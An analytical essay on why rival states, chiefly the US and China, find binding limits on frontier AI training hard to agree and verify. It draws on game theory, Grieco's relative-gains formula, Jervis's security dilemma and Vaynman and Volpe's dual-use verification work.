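# Relative gains and secret cheating as obstacles to binding limits on AI development

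## What a binding limit on AI development asks of a rival state

A binding limit on AI development is a legal obligation between states that caps, pauses or requires permission for AI development above a set level. Companies in the United States and China do most of the world's frontier development, so a limit that left out either country would achieve little. A government that considers joining faces the risk that its rival will sign too and then train a more powerful system in secret. The state that kept its word would then fall behind without knowing it, and may discover the deception too late to respond. Scholars of international politics encountered the same problem in arms control and trade long before AI. They distinguish the fear that a rival will cheat from the fear that it will gain more from an agreement that everyone keeps.

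No binding international limit on frontier training exists as of December 2026. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The US and China reached an understanding that month, but it concerns human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

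### What the limit would restrict

An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed legal definition of the term. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work toward AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This includes the initial training on large datasets and any later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the definition covered only initial training, a developer could take an old model and train it further without limit.

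A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that these runs last months and use a large fraction of a company's computing power, so only a few companies can attempt one, and only once or twice a year. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many. Belfield thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. The data centre for it would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

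A compute threshold limits the number of FLOP used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and once a test has revealed a dangerous one, the model exists and someone can steal it. A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a threshold left unchanged for three years would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Their draft restricts research on training methods for this reason.

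The same draft combines a cap, a licence and a power to pause. The cap bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3×10^24 that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs a licence, which means outside inspectors must approve it before it starts. Below 10^22 anyone may train freely. The treaty's technical body could pause a single run or a whole class of runs, including those already under way, if monitoring turned up worrying behaviour. Governments could also pause all frontier training until some condition was met, and the draft as a whole aims at a halt that might last decades. The drafters call their figures best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

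A cap can be checked by counting operations, without judging any particular model, but a licence requires someone to examine and judge each run. Belfield sketches how a national regulator might move to licensing gradually, first requiring notice of a planned run, then an argument that it is acceptably safe, and finally approval in advance, much as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Under a national licence, the developer discloses its plans to its own government, but under an international one it would also disclose them to a rival state, because the rival is part of the body that grants permission.

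### What an honest state gives up, and what a cheat gains

Suppose China wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP under this draft. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, it must have registered every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a data-centre chip from Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) and moved those clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Before the run, it must file a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. International staff examine these under supervision. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and both must consent in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes. During the run, China must hand over saved copies of the model on request and pause the run if the technical body orders it.

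Delay is the most obvious burden. The draft's article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer, so an American inspector who had doubts, or who had been told to stall, could hold up a Chinese run for months. The loss of secrecy may do more harm. The draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices and provides for access logs and protections against copying, but an engineer who had read a rival's training code would still remember it. China would also lose the freedom to respond to suspected cheating. If its intelligence services suspected a secret American run, it could not lawfully start its own run in the licensed band without an American signature, and it could not start one above the cap without breaking or leaving the agreement. The same would apply to the United States.

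A state that defects covertly, secretly breaking the agreement while appearing to comply, avoids all these burdens. It can train when it likes, using methods its rival has never seen. It also keeps its seat among the inspectors, so it can still read the honest state's code and withhold consent for its training runs. This second advantage, which gets less attention than it deserves, lets a cheating state use the licensing rules to hold back its rival while it secretly moves ahead.

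How much a violator could gain depends on the hardware it can hide. At its rated speed an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. The same 16 chips would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24, and a violator with only small leftover clusters, each working alone, would fall far short of the frontier. Ten thousand hidden chips, however, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, in about twelve days at rated speed, or a little over three weeks at half that. Arms-control specialists use the word breakout for a violation that gives the violator a strategic lead before the other side can respond. These figures suggest that the other side might have only weeks to respond if the chips were already in place.

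A state might hide chips without planning a breakout. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other has hidden some. A cautious government could then keep a reserve as insurance. If its rival found signs of that reserve, it would see them as preparation for a breakout and build a larger reserve of its own. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response.

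### Two games

Game theory can show when a state would want to cheat if it could do so without being discovered. In the tables below, states A and B each choose whether to keep the limit or secretly break it. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

A prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

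| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 for keeping it and 4 for cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 for keeping it and 1 for cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept the limit. Joint cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

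A gets the payoff of 4 only if its cheating stays secret. If B discovers the violation in time and starts training as well, A's payoff falls to 1. With these numbers, if B is honest and the chance of discovery is above one in three, the expected value of cheating is below 3, so A does better by being honest too.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to run after a hare. It differs from the first table in one respect, the value of cheating alone, which is now 2:

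| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A now does better by keeping it too, getting 3 instead of 2, even if nobody would ever discover that A had cheated. If B cheats, A still does better by cheating. Joint restraint and joint cheating are both equilibria, and A's choice depends on what it believes about B. If A thinks B will keep the limit with probability p, keeping it is worth 3p to A and cheating is worth 1 + p, so A keeps the limit if p is greater than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the limit is worth 3p and cheating is worth 1 + 3p, so A does better by cheating however much it trusts B.

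Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The leading state would invite a pre-emptive attack by its rivals and might lose control of the system it built. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power over everyone else at home. Winning the race alone is then worth less than joint restraint, perhaps far less. Their illustrative values are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each state if both race, and 0 for the state left behind. On those values, a state should hold back if it sees a more than one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

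The argument holds only if both governments see the danger that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how a government that takes the danger seriously might race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America abstains. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because building carries the smaller risk. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision. They would do much less to restrain a government that felt sure it could control whatever it built, because that government values winning alone at 4, as in the first table. Counting chips would not show inspectors which of the two tables matches a rival government's view.

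### Two different fears

In both tables, each state cares only about absolute gains, meaning what it gets from an agreement compared with having none. States may also care about relative gains, meaning what they get compared with what the rival gets. Suppose that A and B have 1 each without an agreement, and that an agreement both sides keep would give A 3 and B 6. Both would be better off, but A may still refuse because B gains five points to A's two and could later use the difference against A. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this worry into a formula.

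Even if both sides kept to a limit on AI, it could easily benefit one more than the other, and they might not agree on which one. In 2025 Scher and colleagues put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months. A cap below the current frontier would forbid training runs that American companies could carry out immediately and Chinese companies only later, so Washington could complain that it was giving up its lead for the agreement. Beijing could reply that the cap still allows the use of existing models, the best of which are American, and so keeps China in second place.

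Inspection addresses a state's fear that its rival will cheat in secret. It does not help when the state objects that the terms let its rival gain more, because that gain is legal and visible. Better terms could even out the gains, for example by setting different limits for the two sides or giving the weaker one a share in the benefits of existing models, but they would not make cheating any harder. A state that says "we cannot trust them" may have either objection in mind, so negotiators can spend years addressing the wrong one.

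The two fears can also reinforce each other. In the stag hunt, a state that cheats alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, while joint restraint gives each state 3. If a state values the lead for its own sake at more than one extra point, it prefers cheating alone to joint restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Such a state would cheat even if it were certain that its rival would not.

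## Relative gains: why a state may refuse an agreement that benefits it

Realism is a school of thought about international politics that begins from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could make them keep their promises. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that anarchy leads an insecure state considering a deal that would benefit both sides to ask which of them would gain more, because the other could later use a larger gain to harm it.

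### Grieco's formula

In the 1980s a rival group of scholars, the neoliberal institutionalists, accepted that anarchy makes cooperation hard but argued that international institutions could make it easier. Joseph Grieco replied in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, that states are "defensive positionalists" that care above all about stopping others from gaining on them. He argued that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gain is large.

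Grieco expressed this as a formula for how much an agreement is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. Suppose V is 3 and W is 5. At k = 1 the agreement is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the state accepts. At k = 2 it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the state refuses, although it would have gained 3. In general, a state that gains less than its partner refuses once k exceeds V divided by the gap, which is 1.5 in this example. The same gap of 2 therefore matters much less when the gains are large. With gains of 30 and 32, the state would refuse only if k exceeded 15.

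*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) uses an example to show that the formula is milder than Grieco's own description of how states behave. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5 to the state. The state should accept, although its partner gains more than twice as much. Concern about gaps blocks an agreement only when k is high enough. The formula gives no way to measure k, so an observer can always explain a refusal afterwards by supposing that k was high.

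Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without the agreement. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. This objection matters a great deal for AI, where the alternative to an agreement is a race whose outcome nobody knows.

### When a gap becomes dangerous

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face. In Powell's model, a state that gains more from cooperation can use that advantage to attack its partner. The partner has to worry about unequal gains if the attacker would lose little enough in the fighting to come out ahead. If fighting would be too destructive to be worthwhile, the states can cooperate even when one gains more than the other.

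Suppose A and B each hold half of something worth 10, and an agreement would bring A 3 and B 5. Suppose also that B's larger gain would raise its chance of winning a war for the whole 10 from 50% to 75%. If each side would lose 1 by fighting, whoever wins, B can expect 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 from attacking and only 5 from keeping the peace, so it attacks. A can then expect 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is 3.5 less than it started with. That loss is larger than the 3 it gains from the agreement, so A should refuse. If each side would instead lose 3 by fighting, attacking is worth only 4.5 to B, so B keeps the peace and A should accept. In both cases A's k is zero, because A does not care about B's gains for their own sake.

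The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this with how economists study firms. A firm behaves differently under monopoly and under competition, but economists assume that it wants profit in both. Similarly, a state may worry about gaps in one situation and ignore them in another without any change in what it wants. The useful question is then what makes a state worry. According to the essay, Powell's later work pointed to the security dilemma and to whether military technology favours attack or defence.

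The institutionalists Keohane and Martin (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, writing that the importance of relative gains depends on the number of major powers and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They were replying to the realist John Mearsheimer, who, they noted, had conceded that states may worry less about relative gains when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when each has nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

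The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a modest lead in AI should not make it worthwhile for either to attack the other. The concern would return if AI could locate hidden missiles and submarines or disable the systems that control them. A government can tolerate a gap if it expects the next few training runs to bring only faster economic growth and better software, but not if it expects them to bring a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to let its holder dictate terms to rivals. Much of the disagreement over relative gains in AI therefore comes from different expectations about how powerful AI will become.

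How quickly a gain turns into military strength also matters. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* reports that in the First World War, Britain decided whether and when to ban trade in a product based on how long an enemy would take to convert it into military capability. States trade even with wartime enemies in goods that convert slowly. By that standard, a model that speeds up drug research is a small worry compared with one that can break into computer networks, which is a threat as soon as it finishes training.

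In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains. If he was right, a state might refuse an unequal agreement even where war is out of the question.

### How many states are in the race

How much relative gains matter to a state also depends on how many rivals it has. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. A small change to Grieco's formula shows why. Suppose there is a third state, C, which gains nothing, and A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. A still gets 3 and B still gets 5, but the average for A's rivals is now 2.5, so A comes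 out ahead and should accept at any value of k. If A refuses, B may make the same bargain with C, and A would then fall behind both.

Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof, which he said did not depend on those assumptions. But his result offers little reassurance about AI, because it uses an average that treats every rival as equally threatening. If A thinks B accounts for 90% of the threat and C for 10%, A compares its own gain with a weighted average of 4.5. A then refuses once k exceeds 2, not far above the threshold of 1.5 when B is its only rival. Washington and Beijing each have one serious rival at the frontier of AI, so the two-state case describes their position better than the many-state case.

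Outsiders might also gain from a limit on AI without giving anything up. If the limit reduces the risk of a global catastrophe, C becomes safer even though only A and B accept restrictions. If C gains 4 in this way, the average gain for A's rivals rises to 4.5, and A again refuses once k exceeds 2. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research grants, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods of this kind among many states. That claim rests on a master's dissertation, so it deserves caution, but the arithmetic shows how it could be true.

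Snidal also finds that concern about relative gains does much less damage if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt, joint restraint is worth 3 and cheating alone is worth 2 + 2k under Grieco's formula, so cheating becomes the better choice once k passes 0.5. With Katzke and Futerman's values for a race to superintelligence, joint restraint is worth 10, and k would have to pass 4. So two governments that both consider the race very dangerous can tolerate a good deal of rivalry before it ruins an agreement.

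Keohane and Martin read Snidal as showing that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect if the absolute gains are substantial, or whenever more than two states are involved. Snidal was more careful, writing that the concern may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate, and a few states do dominate AI.

In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several great powers. Alliances shift in such a world, so a state that cuts its trade with one rival cannot count on becoming safer. Cutting trade can also make the rival more hostile. Liberman criticised earlier studies for confusing policies that states adopted to become richer with policies they adopted out of fear. His cases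 show that governments tolerated a rival's gains, but not that they were wise to do so, since both pairs of countries later went to war. The cases are also weak evidence about two states competing over one technology, because they concern ordinary trade in a world of several powers.

Bringing more states into an AI treaty might ease the fear of unequal gains, but it might also make cheating harder to spot. Lieshout pointed out that a small group notices more easily when a member fails to do its part.

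### Freezes, caps and licence queues

A state that leads in AI may refuse to cooperate if cooperation would let its rival improve relative to it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) makes this point about joint research. A binding limit raises the same worry, and which side has more to fear depends on the form of the limit.

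A freeze stops all frontier training at once and leaves each country where it is. With a cap set somewhat above the present frontier, the leader reaches the cap first and must then wait while the follower catches up. Suppose that either limit makes each country safer by 3 points. A country that would have improved its position by 2 points in an open race loses those points if the limit prevents the improvement, and a follower that catches up only because of the limit gains 2 points.

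| Rule | What would happen without it | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The gap stays the same | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Freeze | The follower catches up | 3 | 1 | Follower, if k is above 0.5 |
| Freeze | The leader pulls further ahead | 1 | 3 | Leader, if k is above 0.5 |
| Cap | The gap stays the same | 3 | 5 | Leader, if k is above 1.5 |
| Cap | The follower catches up | 3 | 3 | Neither |
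| Cap | The leader pulls further ahead | 1 | 5 | Leader, if k is above 0.25 |

If both countries expect the gap to stay as it is, the leader should prefer a freeze and the follower a cap. A follower that expects to overtake will dislike a freeze, and a leader that expects to pull away will dislike both rules. The worst case for diplomacy is when both sides are optimistic about their own prospects, because each then sees a freeze as giving up a future advantage and refuses it even if k is modest. If both are pessimistic, both accept it gladly. The two governments' beliefs about the future of the race may therefore matter as much as their distrust of each other, and those beliefs depend partly on how long a lead in AI can last.

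A real cap would help the follower less than the table suggests. Under a compute threshold, a country with better training methods would still get a better model from the same number of operations. The threshold would also leave the two countries with unequal stocks of chips. The country with more chips could run more copies of its models, and could train a larger one sooner if the agreement collapsed. The follower might therefore insist on limiting chip stocks too, which the leader would probably see as a demand for further concessions.

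Under a licensing system, the order in which inspectors review applications affects how many reviews each country gets. Suppose inspectors can review six training runs a year, and American companies apply for eight and Chinese companies for four. If inspectors review applications in order of arrival, and the two countries' applications arrive evenly mixed, the Americans get four reviews and the Chinese two. If inspectors alternate between the countries, each gets three. As the leader, the United States has reason to refuse alternation, while China has reason to refuse order of arrival. Each could call its preference fair, the United States because it treats companies equally and China because it treats countries equally.

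The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds another problem by giving each power a veto, since inspectors for both must consent to each large run. If each side held up all of the other's applications, the licensing system would become a freeze. A freeze would do more harm to a follower that had counted on catching up than to a leader content to stay ahead, so the leader would have less reason to make the system work.

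### Compensating the state that gains less

An agreement that gives the leader 3 and the follower 5 can still succeed if the follower gives something back. A transfer of 1 point leaves each with 4, so Grieco's formula deducts nothing for unequal gains. Both countries also accept any transfer between 0.2 and 1.8 points at k = 2, and between about 0.8 and 1.2 at k = 10. As concern about relative gains grows, the range of acceptable terms narrows toward an even split but never disappears. Relative gains alone therefore cannot prevent an agreement between two states that agree on the figures and can make transfers freely.

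In practice, nobody can measure what a country gives up by accepting a cap, and each government has a reason to exaggerate its own sacrifice. Keohane and Martin argued that institutions can help by showing states how the gains are divided, for example by disclosing the military spending of alliance members. An international body could similarly count chips and test models, but it could not settle a dispute over which country would have won the race without the cap.

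Even with agreed figures, the two sides would still have to divide the benefit. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adopts the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's view that all gains in a bargain are relative, because one side can get a larger share only if the other gets a smaller one. The deal above creates 8 points, and neither government will want to settle for fewer than it could get. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes how this discourages governments from opening talks at all, because a state that seems eager for an agreement invites its rival to demand more. If that holds for AI, a government that warns loudly about catastrophe weakens its bargaining position, which may make governments more reluctant to say publicly how worried they are.

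Unequal limits are the most direct form of compensation. The naval powers tried them between the world wars, when the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. An equivalent rule for AI would let the follower use 60% of the computation that the leader may use. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, five or six months of better methods would make up the difference. A ratio also makes one country's inferiority a matter of law. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that states often use negotiations to secure an advantage, by seeking either stricter limits on an adversary or equal limits on weapons that favour the adversary. The follower would have good reason to suspect that motive in any ratio the leader proposed.

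Side payments could take the form of trade concessions, investment or an end to sanctions. If the follower objected to a freeze, Washington's most obvious offer would be to relax its controls on semiconductor exports. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States designed those controls to protect its advantage in AI, and chips supplied as compensation would make a Chinese breakout easier. Goods that take longer to convert into military strength would be safer to offer, although they might be worth less to Beijing. Timing is also a problem, because a country that receives everything at the start can later leave the agreement, while one that receives instalments must trust the other to continue them. Governments would also have to defend the concessions at home. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an arms control agreement escaping opposition from a significant faction in Congress that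 considered it not worth the concessions.

The leader might instead share the benefits of the models it already has. A freeze would be easier for China to accept if its hospitals and laboratories could use the best American systems. Sharing safety technology with a rival has some precedent. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information. It is much harder to share a capable AI model without giving away its owner's secrets, because a rival could train its own model on the answers. If the leader kept the model on its own servers, it could cut off access whenever relations soured, which would make the offer worth less to the follower.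 It could hand over a copy instead, but it could never take that copy back.

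## The security dilemma when civilian and military AI look alike

Side payments can even out the gains from an agreement, but they don't show either government what the other wants its AI for. A state that builds powerful AI only to protect itself may look exactly like one that wants to dominate. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that two variables explain much of why this problem, the security dilemma, is far worse in some conditions than in others.

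### Jervis's four worlds

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its land than to defend one's own. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar of the rival's spending on offence, a state can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If offence is more cost-effective, both sides acquire offensive weapons, and in a crisis each is tempted to strike first.

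The other variable is whether observers can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. Forts, for example, cannot advance into a neighbour's territory. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning because it must first acquire the weapons it needs. States can also agree to ban those weapons and keep the defensive ones. Together the variables produce four worlds:

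| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states must arm like aggressors | World 2: a milder security dilemma, because states can respond slowly and with restraint |
| **Attack and defence look different** | World 3: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | World 4: doubly stable |

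Jervis thought most of history resembled World 2. Europe before 1914 came close to World 1, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. He treated nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defence because, although nobody can stop the missiles, retaliation would destroy the attacker.

On the second variable, offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps a defender repair them and an attacker exploit them, and its training looks the same in both cases. That suggests World 1 if AI favours attack, or World 2 if it favours defence.

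*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most economically valuable mental work. James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state wipe out a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, because the attacker could not test its plan in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. That would leave nuclear-armed rivals in World 2. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent, which is how states behave in World 1. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, so the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an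 attack even if such a strike were impossible. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, that might not make anyone safer unless Washington and Beijing also believed a disarming strike was impossible.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, but they think outsiders could recognise a project to build it. Their scenario is closest to World 3, where states face serious danger but get some warning. But outsiders could not tell the owner's motive just from seeing the project. Jervis noted that if attack has a large enough advantage, even a peaceful state may acquire offensive weapons, so the government behind the project might only be frightened.

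### Trust as a belief about the other side

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as the probability one state assigns to the other wanting security rather than dominance. A state that wants security has the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt, while one that wants dominance has those of the prisoner's dilemma. A security-seeking state keeps a limit only if its trust in the other is above one half. Two states that both want only security may therefore fail to agree, because neither can see the other's payoffs.

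Both types will say they want peace, so A has to judge B by its actions. A costly signal is a step that a state seeking security would take and a state seeking dominance would not. Suppose A will break the limit unless B first makes a gesture of restraint, such as dismantling a reserve of chips. Without the gesture, B gets 1 whatever its type. If B makes the gesture, A trusts it. A security-seeking B then keeps the limit and gets 3, while a dominance-seeking B cheats and gets 4.

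If both types lose 1 by making the gesture, both will make it and A learns nothing. A larger loss does not help if it is the same for both, because the security-seeking state would accept a loss of at most 2 and the dominance-seeking state would accept up to 3. The dominance-seeking state has to lose more. Suppose a security-seeking state loses 1 by dismantling the reserve, but a dominance-seeking state that was counting on those chips for a breakout loses 3.5. The security-seeking state makes the gesture and ends up with 2, while the dominance-seeking state would end up with only 0.5, so it keeps its chips and reveals its intentions. Kydd saw signals of this kind in Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War, such as his cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, which an expansionist government would have been reluctant to make.

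Governments find it hard to signal their intentions in AI because the same chips train commercial and military models. A government that stopped all frontier training would reveal a lot about its intentions, but it would also give up economic growth and medical research. If those losses exceeded 2 in the example, even a security-seeking state would refuse. Closing a single military project would sacrifice less, but it would reveal little if the work could continue at a commercial laboratory.

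Mueller's chapter mentions a more drastic option, in which the United States deliberately leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack. In Kydd's terms this might work as a signal, since a state planning to dominate others would have more reason to fear an attack on its data centres. Mueller doubts this would be easy, because American AI infrastructure is large, has a lot of spare capacity and is mostly privately owned. He also warns that reputations change slowly, so restraint may not change a suspicious rival's opinion much.

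### The dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use "distinguishability" to mean how easily a rival can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Jervis used the term for a different question, whether weapons for attack can be told from weapons for defence. A tank is easy to tell from a tractor, but it can serve either an invader or a defender. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four things: what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions share a development process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, spies or inspectors must look more closely to catch a violation.

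Their second dimension is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes close inspection dangerous. Suppose a treaty limited armed drones, and foreign inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it was not making armed ones. They might learn the weak points of other military drones, how many drones the country could produce in wartime, and trade secrets such as the design of power systems. In this transparency–security trade-off, inspections that can prove compliance may also reveal information that weakens the inspected state.

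Vaynman and Volpe apply the two dimensions to 24 military technologies. Some changed over time, so there are 29 cases in all:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection: nuclear and chemical technology | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970 |

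In the dead zone, states need close inspection to catch cheating, but it would reveal more than they can safely disclose. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem. They had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise heavy guns and armour in a shipyard. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They raised no wider military concern, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

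The history of rockets gives the theory some of its best support. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened underground silos, while civilian rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

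Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspection, because American intelligence expected to recognise them. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said the inspections needed for a ban could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

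Political hostility alone cannot explain that failure, because the same two governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987. It is harder to tell how much distinguishability contributed in the rocket case, because satellite surveillance also improved and the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear forces between 1964 and the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the ratings themselves, scoring each technology only as high or low on each dimension. One of their five dead-zone cases did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count it as support for their theory because nobody could verify it properly, which suggests that the dead zone makes agreements unreliable more than it stops governments from signing them.

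They end their study by warning that limits on military AI face insurmountable obstacles. That goes further than their evidence, because none of their 29 cases closely resembles a limit on AI training. They left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, including microprocessors and electricity, because states had little to gain from restricting them and the lack of treaties would therefore prove little. But AI mostly improves other systems, and a compute threshold would be enforced by controlling microprocessors.

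### A cartel instead of an inspectorate

Vaynman and Volpe return to AI in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues and argue against an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear plants do not supply weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors work in relatively isolated facilities. An agency inspecting a general-purpose AI model, they say, would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it to be effective, which could expose both military systems and commercial secrets. In their view, the harm to security from that much openness would always outweigh the benefit of restraint.

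Vaynman and Volpe want governments to keep AI-equipped weapons recognisable, which AI is making harder. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a navy could put missile launchers on a cargo ship with AI navigation and pass it off as a merchant vessel. Vaynman and Volpe think the leading states and companies all have reason to resist this trend, because recognisable weapons deter rivals and leave open the possibility of limiting a particular weapon later.

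Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, since export controls did not stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. They also think a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many other states and companies. They therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in ways that auditors can follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to receive military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe compare the cartel to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their own exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

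Companies would join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are major buyers of AI, so they could put similar pressure on AI companies.

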